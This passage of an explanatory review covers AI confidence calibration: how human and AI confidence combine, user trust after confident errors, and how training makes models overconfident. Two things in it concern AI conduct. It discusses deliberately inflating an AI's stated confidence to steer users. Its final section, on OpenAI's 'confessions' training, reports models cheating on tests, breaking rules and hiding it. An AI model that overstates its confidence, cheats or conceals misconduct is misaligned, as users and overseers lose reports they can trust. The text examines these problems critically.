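The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 payments it rated at 40% are fraudulent, as are 20 of the 100 it rated at 20%. But among the payments the clerk finds suspicious, fraud is more common at 20% than at 40%. This could happen if the AI's rating and her suspicion are both based on the same warning sign in the payments at 40%, such as a foreign account, so that her suspicion adds no information. At 20%, she may have noticed something that the AI has no data about.

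Her best policy is to hold suspicious payments when the AI's figure is 20% and release everything else, which gives 145 correct decisions out of 200. Hardly anyone would think of this, because it means treating a higher risk of fraud as a reason to release a payment. The more natural policy is to hold suspicious payments only when the figure is 40%, but that gives 130 correct decisions, fewer than the 140 she would get by releasing every payment.

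The theorem identifies a condition that rules out such cases, which Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez call alignment. Write h for the person's own estimate that something is true, b for the AI's stated probability, and P(h, b) for how often it really is true when the two have those values. Confidence is aligned if:

P(h, b) ≤ P(h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

The condition is that the true probability never falls when one estimate rises and the other doesn't fall. If it holds, at least one of the best policies is also natural, meaning that a higher estimate from either the person or the AI never makes her less inclined to act. She can then limit her search to natural policies. The condition fails in the bank example because, when the clerk is suspicious, the true share of fraud drops from 60% to 40% as the AI's figure rises from 20% to 40%.

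Developers can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI's figures separately for each level of the person's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, they would record the clerk's impression of each payment before showing her a figure. Where the AI now shows 20%, it would show 60% for payments she found suspicious and 7% for the rest. Figures of 40% would stay the same. If the clerk then held every payment above 50%, she would make 145 correct decisions, the most possible with this information.

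Vodrahalli and colleagues also adapted the AI's figures to people, but their adjustment made the figures less accurate. Multicalibration makes them accurate within each group of cases as well as overall, so nobody has to mislead the clerk. It is difficult in practice because the developers need to know how confident she is in each case, and need enough past cases at every level of her confidence to calculate the figures.

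*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea in an online card game with about 700 participants. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence was better aligned with their own, and recalibrating it to fit their confidence improved both alignment and decisions. A card game suits this test because the experimenters know the true odds and can control which cards the person and the AI each see. In most jobs, developers would have to estimate how the person's knowledge overlaps with the AI's, and the overlap could change as the person gained experience.

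### Honesty, and users who learn

An exaggerated confidence figure is false even if it leads someone to a better decision. Li and colleagues warn that a developer who adjusts an AI's stated confidence according to how much users trust it could also steer them into choices that harm them, particularly if someone else profits. A user who saw only the adjusted figure could not tell whether the change was meant to help them. Fregosi and colleagues accept that exaggeration may be a useful nudge in simple settings, but consider it risky where mistakes are serious and people have to answer for their decisions.

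People use stated confidence for more than choosing between two answers. A doctor may use it to decide whether to order another test, and a manager to decide how many of an AI's answers to have someone check. Suppose an AI states 90% confidence in answers that each have an 80% chance of being right. The inflated figure can help an overconfident user accept one of those answers, but a manager who relies on it would expect half as many errors as there will be.

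Exaggerating the AI's confidence may also change the behaviour it was meant to correct. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, so their own judgements may become less useful as a check. Li and colleagues found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in themselves can also move towards the AI's. If the exaggeration makes the user who felt 85% sure feel 88% sure, it loses part of its advantage.

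The benefit may not last once users learn how often the AI is right. Suppose the overconfident user keeps a record and finds that answers given with 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time. If she then reads 90% as 80%, which is below her own 85% confidence, she will go back to rejecting the AI's better answers. The developer could raise the figure again, but stated confidence can't go above 100%. If the figure were accurate, experience would give her a reason to rely on it. Vodrahalli and colleagues' results therefore apply best to people who use an AI briefly or rarely find out whether it was right.

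There are ways to deal with people's overconfidence without misstating the AI's confidence. Ma and colleagues tested feedback training that helped people judge their own accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues recommend taking some decisions away from people. In their experiment, the best policy let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident, so people could not overrule it there, and gave people the uncertain cases along with the AI's full prediction.

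That policy depends even more on high confidence being accurate. Suppose an organisation lets an AI decide every case in which it claims at least 90% confidence. If the AI claims exactly 90% in 1,000 cases and is right in 80% of them, 200 wrong decisions will go through instead of the expected 100, and no person will have looked at any of them.

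## Whether people notice wrong confidence, and what happens when they are told

A user can learn almost nothing from a single answer about whether an AI's stated confidence is accurate, because even a calibrated AI gets some answers wrong. To discover that answers given with 80% confidence are right only 70% of the time, she has to check many of them and keep count, or someone has to tell her.

### How many answers a user would have to check

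Suppose an AI states 80% confidence in every answer and a user checks n of them. Even if the figure is accurate, the share of right answers in her sample will differ from 80% by chance. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of that difference, where p is the AI's true accuracy:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Ten answers are too few to distinguish an AI that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time. At 80% accuracy, the standard error over ten answers is about 13 percentage points, and the AI will get seven or fewer right about a third of the time. Seven is also the typical score for an AI with 70% accuracy.

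Researchers usually treat a result as more than chance if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from the expected value. With 62 answers, that distance is ten points, so a score of 70% would just count as evidence of overconfidence. But an AI that is right 70% of the time will score higher than that in about half of such samples, and the user would then miss the problem. For an 80% chance of noticing it, she needs about 137 answers:

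n = ((1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7))² ≈ 137

The number falls quickly as the gap grows.

| AI's stated confidence | AI's accuracy | Answers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | about 530 |
| 80% | 70% | about 140 |
| 80% | 60% | about 36 |
| 80% | 50% | about 16 |

The calculation assumes that the user finds out which answers were right. If she doesn't, she can only compare the AI's answers with her own. Suppose she is right 65% of the time when choosing between three cities, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She will agree with an AI that is right 70% of the time on about 51% of photographs, and with one that is right 80% of the time on about 56%. To detect this difference, she would need roughly 860 photographs and would have to know her own accuracy. This is consistent with the first city experiment, in which only about a quarter of people recognised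 the wrong confidence after ten photographs without feedback.

An error is stronger evidence of overconfidence when the AI claimed to be almost certain. If two AIs both claim 99% confidence, but one is right 99% of the time and the other only 70%, the second makes 30 times as many errors. If both had claimed 80%, and the first were right 80% of the time and the second still 70%, the second would make only one and a half times as many. Someone who loses trust after one very confident mistake may therefore be drawing a reasonable conclusion.

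### A betting game with feedback

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied how people respond over time when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. Each participant saw 60 questions, one after another, with a simulated AI's answer and a confidence percentage. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgment, then learned the truth and won or lost that amount. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know the answers or look them up, and the AI's confidence was their main clue.

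For most of the game, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this calibrated, but the AI was underconfident, because its confidence averaged only about 57%. Its confidence was still good at separating right answers from wrong ones, since every answer above 55% was right and every answer below 45% was wrong.

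One group saw this pattern throughout. The other two groups saw it for the first ten questions and the last 45, with five answers in between whose confidence was misleading. In one of these groups, those five answers were wrong and had 70% to 100% confidence. In the other, they were right and had 10% to 40% confidence.

People who saw no misleading answers soon learned to bet more. They bet an average of 7 cents and judged the AI's answers correctly 89% of the time. People who saw confident errors bet an average of 5 cents and judged the answers correctly 78% of the time. Compared with the same person's earlier bets, bets after the confident errors were 1.4 cents lower. Correct answers given with low confidence also lowered bets, but by less.

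Hesitant right answers reduced people's later winnings almost as much as confident errors did. People won about 4.0 cents per question after seeing confident errors, 4.2 cents after seeing hesitant right answers, and 5.2 cents if they had seen neither. Measuring trust alone would have greatly understated the cost of underconfidence.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors:

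| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error did not lower bets by a statistically significant amount, but five errors lowered them about as much as seven or nine did. In the last 20 questions, after the AI had behaved normally for at least 25, people who had seen five errors still bet 1.5 cents less than people who had seen none. People's ability to judge the AI recovered sooner than their willingness to bet. In the group that saw nine errors, correct judgements rose from 72% to 84%, while the average bet rose by only 0.2 cents.

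This caution cost people money, but it was understandable. If an AI's confidence averages 85% and is accurate, it will get all five answers wrong in only about one of every 13,000 sets of five. Participants could tell that something had changed, and they could not know whether it would happen again.

The loss of trust also spread to other subjects. In a version with both trivia and mathematics questions, the AI made its confident errors in only one subject. Bets on that subject fell by 0.94 cents, and bets on the other fell by 0.53 cents.

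People could bet that an answer was wrong, so a low bet meant that they were unsure how to read the AI. The bets are therefore closer to a measure of trust in the AI's confidence than of trust in its answers. The design also can't fully separate the effect of wrong confidence from the effect of wrong answers, because people who saw the confident errors saw more errors overall. A group that saw five extra wrong answers at low confidence would have settled this. There is indirect evidence that people mind low-confidence errors less. In the group that saw no misleading answers, the AI still got 30% of its answers wrong, usually at low confidence, and bets rose anyway.

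The whole game took less than seven minutes on average. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people often use real systems in short sessions, and that the time between sessions might weaken the effect.

### When people find out that an adviser was overconfident

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had already found, in two experiments on human witnesses, that an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it (*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*). The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one of the experiments. People compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, they believed the less confident one more.

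The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but people seem to have used it to judge how far to trust each witness's confidence, and then applied that judgement to the rest of the testimony. The spread of distrust from mathematics to trivia in the betting game looks similar.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people use confidence as a sign of knowledge only until they learn how well it matches accuracy. In two further experiments with opposing witnesses, the witnesses' credibility depended on how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. The ability to judge this match may develop with age, since *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults discredited poorly calibrated informants, while children aged five and six used confidence and accuracy but not the relationship between them.

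Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, also found that accurate advisers gained from showing confidence, while people gave little credibility to advisers who were confident and inaccurate. But when feedback was unavailable or costly to get, people went back to believing the more confident adviser. An overconfident adviser therefore loses little credibility with clients who never check, and the same may be true of an overconfident AI.

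These findings also imply that stating doubt before a mistake should reduce the loss of trust that follows. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt tested this with an artificial teammate in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (2022). Participants searched a house in an online simulation, and about halfway through, the agent gave them wrong advice. Among civilians, trust fell less if the agent had expressed uncertainty about that advice. A parallel experiment with military participants did not find this effect, although people in both experiments trusted the agent more when it communicated uncertainty. The agent's doubt about the wrong advice was justified, so the civilian result doesn't show whether trust would also fall less for an agent that doubts its right answers.

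### Telling people that the confidence is wrong

Users can rarely detect miscalibration themselves, so the obvious remedy is to tell them about it. Li and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, with the same city photographs and 126 new participants. The AI's accuracy and its three levels of confidence were unchanged.

Before the ten practice photographs, participants read that their AI was "unconfident", "well-calibrated" or "overconfident", with an explanation and an example. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and confirm they had understood it. After each practice photograph, they learned whether their final answer was right, and after all ten they saw the AI's overall accuracy and their own. They then filled in the trust questionnaire and judged 30 more photographs without feedback.

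Most people could now identify the problem. With the underconfident AI, 32 of the 42 people described it correctly, compared with 12 in the first experiment. For the overconfident AI, the number rose from 11 to 31. This was partly a test of memory, because participants had read the correct description before practising. The practice alone could hardly have taught it to them, since an AI that claims 80% confidence could easily get seven out of ten answers right even if its confidence were accurate. About a quarter still chose a different description from the one they had read.

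Trust fell on all three scales when the confidence was wrong. The table shows average ratings on a 1-to-7 scale in the first experiment, without the extra information, and in the second, with it.

| AI's average stated confidence | Trust in its answers | Trust in its confidence scores | Trust in its overall ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.0 → 4.4 | 4.9 → 4.3 | 4.9 → 4.3 |
| 70% | 5.2 → 5.0 | 5.1 → 4.9 | 5.2 → 4.9 |
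| 80% | 5.2 → 4.4 | 4.9 → 4.2 | 5.2 → 4.2 |

All the falls in the first and last rows were statistically significant, and none in the middle row was. People with the well-calibrated AI also saw it get three out of ten photographs wrong, so seeing mistakes was not enough to destroy trust.

The information changed people's behaviour mainly when the AI was overconfident:

| AI's average stated confidence | Switched to the AI's answer | Switched to it when it was wrong | Did not switch to it when it was right | Gain in accuracy |
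|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% → 45% | 30% → 32% | 83% → 80% | 6.5 → 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% → 59% | 28% → 29% | 73% → 73% | 11.9 → 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% → 46% | 41% → 32% | 73% → 80% | 7.2 → 8.0 points |

People who knew their AI was overconfident over-relied on it less but under-relied on it more, and their gain in accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.62). People who knew their AI was underconfident behaved much as before, even though they now had a reason to follow it more.

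Li and colleagues ran the two experiments separately, so differences between the participants could explain some of the changes. Comparisons within the second experiment avoid that problem and support the same conclusion. Both groups with a miscalibrated AI rejected more right answers and gained less accuracy than the group with the well-calibrated one, but neither followed significantly more or fewer wrong answers.

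### Why a warning about confidence can sound like a warning about answers

People using the overconfident AI would have done best to subtract ten points from each confidence figure and otherwise carry on as before. This would have given them roughly the same information as the people with the well-calibrated AI, and they could have hoped for a similar gain of about 12 points. Instead, they seem to have concluded that the AI was worse at recognising cities.

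Some loss of trust was reasonable. A person who believes that an AI is right 80% of the time should trust its answers less after learning that the true figure is 70%. But that can't explain why people trusted the overconfident AI's answers less than the well-calibrated AI's, because both AIs were right 70% of the time and both groups of people had seen that figure at the end of practice.

The wording may have contributed. It didn't give the size of this AI's error, and its example was an AI that is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. Anyone who applied the same 20-point correction would have read 80% as 60%. People were right about 65% of the time without help, so they would then have had good reason to prefer their own answers.

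This explanation fits the underconfident AI less well. Its description gave the example of an AI that claims 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time, so its answers are more accurate than it claims. Trust in the answers still fell by about 0.6 points, which is the clearest sign that people treated a fault in the AI's confidence as a fault in the AI generally. Across the second experiment, people who trusted the confidence scores less also trusted the answers less (a correlation of 0.65).

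Li and colleagues suggest that people may apply the same standards to an AI as to a colleague, and so see overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill. A simpler possibility is that people hear "unconfident" as a criticism, even when the word is defined for them, because in everyday speech an unconfident adviser is one whose advice may be poor.

A more useful warning might therefore replace the label with the AI's actual accuracy, such as "When this AI reports 80% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time." Such a message, which the experiment did not test, would tell people how much to correct the scores and would show that the underconfident AI was more accurate than its scores suggested. But a developer who knows the actual accuracy could correct the scores directly, and Li and colleagues regard calibrating the AI as the real solution. Until then, they favour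 telling people about the problem over hiding the scores, because hiding them would also remove any useful information they contain.

### General advice to be sceptical

Many chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. Such a warning is even less specific than the label "overconfident", since it doesn't identify what is wrong or which answers to doubt. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a similar instruction with 131 people, who either sorted geometric shapes into two types or decided whether pictures were real or AI-generated.

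Participants first did the task alone and later repeated it with advice from a simulated AI that stated no confidence. They all read that the AI was very good but might make errors. One group also read that human intuition could help them spot those errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The AI's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

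| Instruction | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Use the AI | 85.9% | 46.0% |
| Use the AI but stay sceptical | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The instruction to be sceptical made almost no difference. After adjusting for how well people had done alone, Peters and Scharlau found that participants told to be sceptical benefited slightly less from right advice, with no clear reduction in the harm from wrong advice. This trade-off is similar to the one in the city experiment, but much smaller. A warning that appears once may be too easy to forget. Peters and Scharlau cite another experiment in which a disclaimer reduced over-reliance, possibly because it stayed on the screen throughout.

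The bad stretch of advice did not have a lasting effect on how people used the AI. Their performance fell while the advice was poor and returned to its earlier level when the advice improved. In the betting game, however, people stayed cautious long after the AI's confidence had become reliable again. One likely reason is that the betting game revealed every error, whereas Peters and Scharlau gave feedback during practice with the shapes but apparently not while people were working with the AI. Their participants' ratings of trust and distrust changed during the bad stretch, but the direction is unclear. Trust rose according to the abstract but fell according to the discussion.

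### How often people check outside the laboratory

Biswas and Lin studied records of real conversations, which give a rough idea of how often users question an AI. In 368,644 exchanges, the AI made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message responded to it. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these exchanges, and carried on without visibly questioning it in the rest.

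Even the 28.7% does not measure feedback. A user who asks "Are you sure?" gets another statement from the same AI, which may be as overconfident as the first. A user who disputes an answer may know better or be mistaken. The records also omit web searches, questions to colleagues, and every answer that ended a conversation, so the true rate of checking could be higher or lower.

The labels are imperfect too. A language model classified the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels in the samples reviewed. Nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

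Users' questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of answers. These sceptical conversations made up 14% of conversations about technical help but only 5% of those about writing. People can often test technical advice by trying it, which may give them more reason to go back and dispute it.

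Whether an answer expressed doubt made little difference to how people responded. After adjusting for factors such as topic and length, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher when the AI expressed uncertainty, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In conversations about technical help, uncertain answers drew slightly more requests for confirmation but fewer challenges. The lower number of challenges fits the idea that people forgive hedged mistakes more easily, but the records can't be used to tell whether hedging caused it or whether the answers were wrong.

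At this rate, few users are likely to check enough answers to judge an AI's calibration. Suppose a user checks 28.7% of an AI's checkable answers and always finds out the truth. She needs 137 checked answers to distinguish 70% accuracy from a stated 80%, so the AI would have to give her about 480 checkable answers. That would take nearly 130 conversations at the average number per conversation in these records. She would also have to note the stated confidence each time and check answers at random, not just those that looked doubtful. An organisation that recorded results for all its users could collect 137 checked answers much sooner.

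## How accurate AI systems' reports about themselves are

Few users will check enough answers to find out whether an AI's stated confidence is accurate, so they depend on developers to make it accurate. Its accuracy depends on how developers obtain the confidence figure, what they rewarded during training, and whether the figure is for a short answer or a long task.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

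Developers have four main ways to get a confidence figure from a language model. One is to read the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text as it writes, but these depend partly on the wording. If a model splits its probability between "Lincoln" and "Abraham Lincoln", each answer looks doubtful although both are right. A popular misconception can also get a high probability because it is so predictable. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold these probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*.

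The simplest method is to ask the model to write a percentage beside its answer. This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the percentage like any other text, so the figure may depend more on how people usually write about confidence than on the answer. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but the percentages they write follow an almost unrelated pattern. The cosine similarity between the two was below 0.04, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction. A model can therefore state a wrong percentage even when it contains the information for a better one.

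A developer can also show the model its finished answer and ask how likely it is to be right. Researchers call this estimate P(True). But a model that lacks a fact when it answers still lacks it when it checks, so it can repeat the mistake. The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This exposes errors that vary between attempts, but not errors that the model makes every time.

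In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared written percentages, P(True) and agreement with three further answers as measures of confidence. DeepSeek Flash answered 91% of the 99 trivia questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 92%.

| Source of the figure | DeepSeek Flash: discrimination (AUC) | DeepSeek Flash: calibration error (ECE) | Sonnet 5: discrimination (AUC) | Sonnet 5: calibration error (ECE) |
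|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage written with the answer | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| P(True) | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Agreement | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.14 |

The written percentages separated right answers from wrong ones very well, and agreement between repeated answers did so least well. In four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Sonnet 5's eight, all three further answers repeated the mistake, so anyone who treated unanimous agreement as proof would have accepted those six wrong answers. P(True) worked well for Sonnet 5 but made DeepSeek Flash underconfident, with an average of 78%. Averaging the written percentage with the agreement score did not reliably improve the results.

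Meyer and colleagues then kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for P(True). One version used different words to ask for the probability that the answer was right. Another asked for the probability that it was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. The resulting probabilities changed by four to eight percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed the 80% threshold. An organisation that checks only answers rated below 80% would check a different set depending on how it phrased the question.

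The high scores for discrimination are based on only eight or nine errors per model, and they exceed the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that an earlier review found for realistic factual questions. They also depended on correcting the answer key, because automatic marking had counted four of DeepSeek Flash's right answers and three of Sonnet 5's as wrong. A right answer given with high confidence looks like overconfidence when it is marked wrong.

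### Figures for current models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They scored each stated probability p with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% each time scores 0.1875 on average.

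| Model or person | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Guessing at 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing at 25%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, behind Google's previous generation.

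The Brier score rewards accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration, so a model can score well without being well calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall and scored about 0.143, so its actual score shows that its stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got only 70.5% right. Stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, about twice the volunteer's actual score. The volunteer gained far more than Gemini from knowing which answers to doubt, although one person is a weak basis for comparing humans with machines.

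Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. One kind was about facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The stronger models tended to state 25% confidence on these questions but guessed right more often than that.

Most users never ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, so they see only the doubt it expresses unprompted. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured this doubt in *Wrong with Confidence* by giving five publicly downloadable models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version with its subject missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

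The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only a third of the incomplete questions. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions. They did not hedge three quarters of their wrong answers. They hedged 27% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

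The models' wording still distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56). Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. The models were told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, so they might express more doubt in ordinary use. Duan and colleagues found that people and models attach different probabilities to the same words, so even a well-placed hedge may mislead.

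### How training makes confidence inaccurate

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, favours calibration because it penalises the model for giving low probability to the text that came next. If the model gives one class of continuations too much probability, lowering it reduces the penalty, so training tends to correct the error.

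Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, can worsen a model's calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's internal probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can also worsen the calibration of the confidence that models state in words, according to *Position* (2026), a paper about training models to be self-consistent.

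Models guess when they are unsure partly because developers judge them by accuracy. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose training data and methods partly by these scores, so the incentive affects models even if nobody trains them directly on the tests.

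A later version of the work, published in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two models on a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

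Kalai and colleagues also tried to reduce errors in models from four companies by having each model answer each question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer aiming for the highest accuracy would have rejected the change.

They propose penalising wrong answers and telling the model the size of the penalty. Suppose a model should answer only when its chance of being right, p, is above a threshold t. A penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each error achieves this, because the expected score for answering is:

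p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is three points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2.

Accuracy grading explains why models guess, but it explains less well why their guesses sound certain, since a grader that looks only for the right answer would give "Paris" and "possibly Paris" the same mark. The preferences of the people who rate answers during training may explain the certainty. Developers often use these ratings to train a reward model, which then scores answers automatically. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that reward models inherit raters' preference for confident, fluent answers, so a model can score higher by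 sounding sure than by being right. The paper is reviewing earlier research, not reporting a new experiment, but because raters are also readers, its account fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that readers give more credence to confident and longer explanations.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can encourage a model to state its confidence accurately by basing its reward on both that confidence and whether the answer is correct. A common reward, based on the Brier score, is one minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model maximises its average reward by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for stating 100% and 0.75 for stating 50%.

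*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes the effect of training a model to state its confidence after it finishes reasoning. Before the training, most of the model's errors came with more than 70% confidence. Afterwards, the model was mostly uncertain when it was wrong, and its reasoning was no less accurate. On one set of questions, errors with very high confidence nearly disappeared, but some errors still came with moderate confidence.

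### From answers to tasks

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and can fail even if it handles most of them correctly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents can predict their own success on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test in which an agent typically has to change several files.

For each task, one copy of a model wrote the code and other copies estimated the chance of success. Some made their estimate before the work began. Others judged whether the finished code was correct, either after just reading it or after also searching it for bugs. The table compares their average estimates with the share of tasks the model solved. Some of these averages were calculated by adding the reported overconfidence to the actual success rate.

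| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before starting | Estimate after reading the code | Estimate after searching for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All three models overestimated their success at every stage. Their estimates also barely separated successes from failures, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.64. Seeing the finished code did not clearly improve the estimates. On one task where the code failed, the copy that judged the task in advance estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would need a name it might not know. The copy that read the finished code, which looked plausible, estimated 82%.

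Searching for bugs reduced every model's overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for code that worked and code that didn't, so it became more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for code that failed, but this could be chance because so few tasks succeeded.

Agreement between models, like agreement between repeated answers, was not a reliable sign of accuracy. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

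Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates of the chance of success while the work was under way. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The estimates fell more on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points), so a falling estimate did not indicate that the model was going to fail.

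*Last Step Matters* (2026) suggests a reason why confidence midway through a task can be misleading in agents that search for information. These agents often switch from one line of search to another, so an agent may have low confidence just before it recovers, or high confidence before it makes a mistake.

The copies in the coding experiment could read the code but not run it or its tests. An agent that can test its own work might judge it better. All three models also have newer versions, which may be more accurate about themselves. Still, the results show that a model's stated confidence can be accurate for short answers but inaccurate for tasks, where the model has to judge many steps at once.

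Training may also help. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model with seven billion parameters to state at every step its chance of eventually completing the task. The reward for each estimate depended on whether the attempt succeeded. When the model practised household tasks in a text-based simulation, its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before.

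The model learned a narrower skill than those figures suggest. From its first step it could recognise which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a related test on recorded attempts, training raised the AUC from near 0.50 to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated settings. But a formula using only the step number and output length did as well or better in two of the three, so part of the model's apparent ability to predict outcomes may have come from recognising how far along the attempt was.

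### Reports about conduct and goals

Researchers can compare an AI's answer with an answer key and test whether its code works. To check its report about its own conduct, they need a record of what it did, and they have to judge whether it broke a rule. A report about its goals is harder still to check, because there is no agreed way to observe those goals independently of the report.

OpenAI has trained models to report misconduct in a second output, called a confession, that follows the main answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* explains that graders judge the confession only on honesty, but judge the main answer on many other things as well. A model that admits to cheating on a test or ignoring an instruction earns a reward for the admission and keeps whatever it earned by cheating (four OpenAI researchers, quoted in Willison, 2026). If confessing cost the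 model that earlier reward, it would have a reason to hide what it had done.

eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that in tests designed to provoke misconduct, models broke the rules and failed to confess in about 4.4% of cases on average. That figure depends on both how often models misbehaved and how often they hid it. It could mean that they misbehaved in 44% of cases and confessed nine times out of ten, or that they misbehaved in 8.8% and confessed half the time. A more direct result is that in some tests of cheating, models that broke the rules admitted it nearly 90% of the time.

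The training still needs a grader that can recognise an honest confession. OpenAI argues that this grader can be imperfect. If it accepts honest confessions 60% of the time and false ones 50% of the time, honesty earns more reward on average. Honest confessions should also be easier to verify, because a model that broke a rule deliberately can point to the evidence, and the grader then has to check only that claim instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

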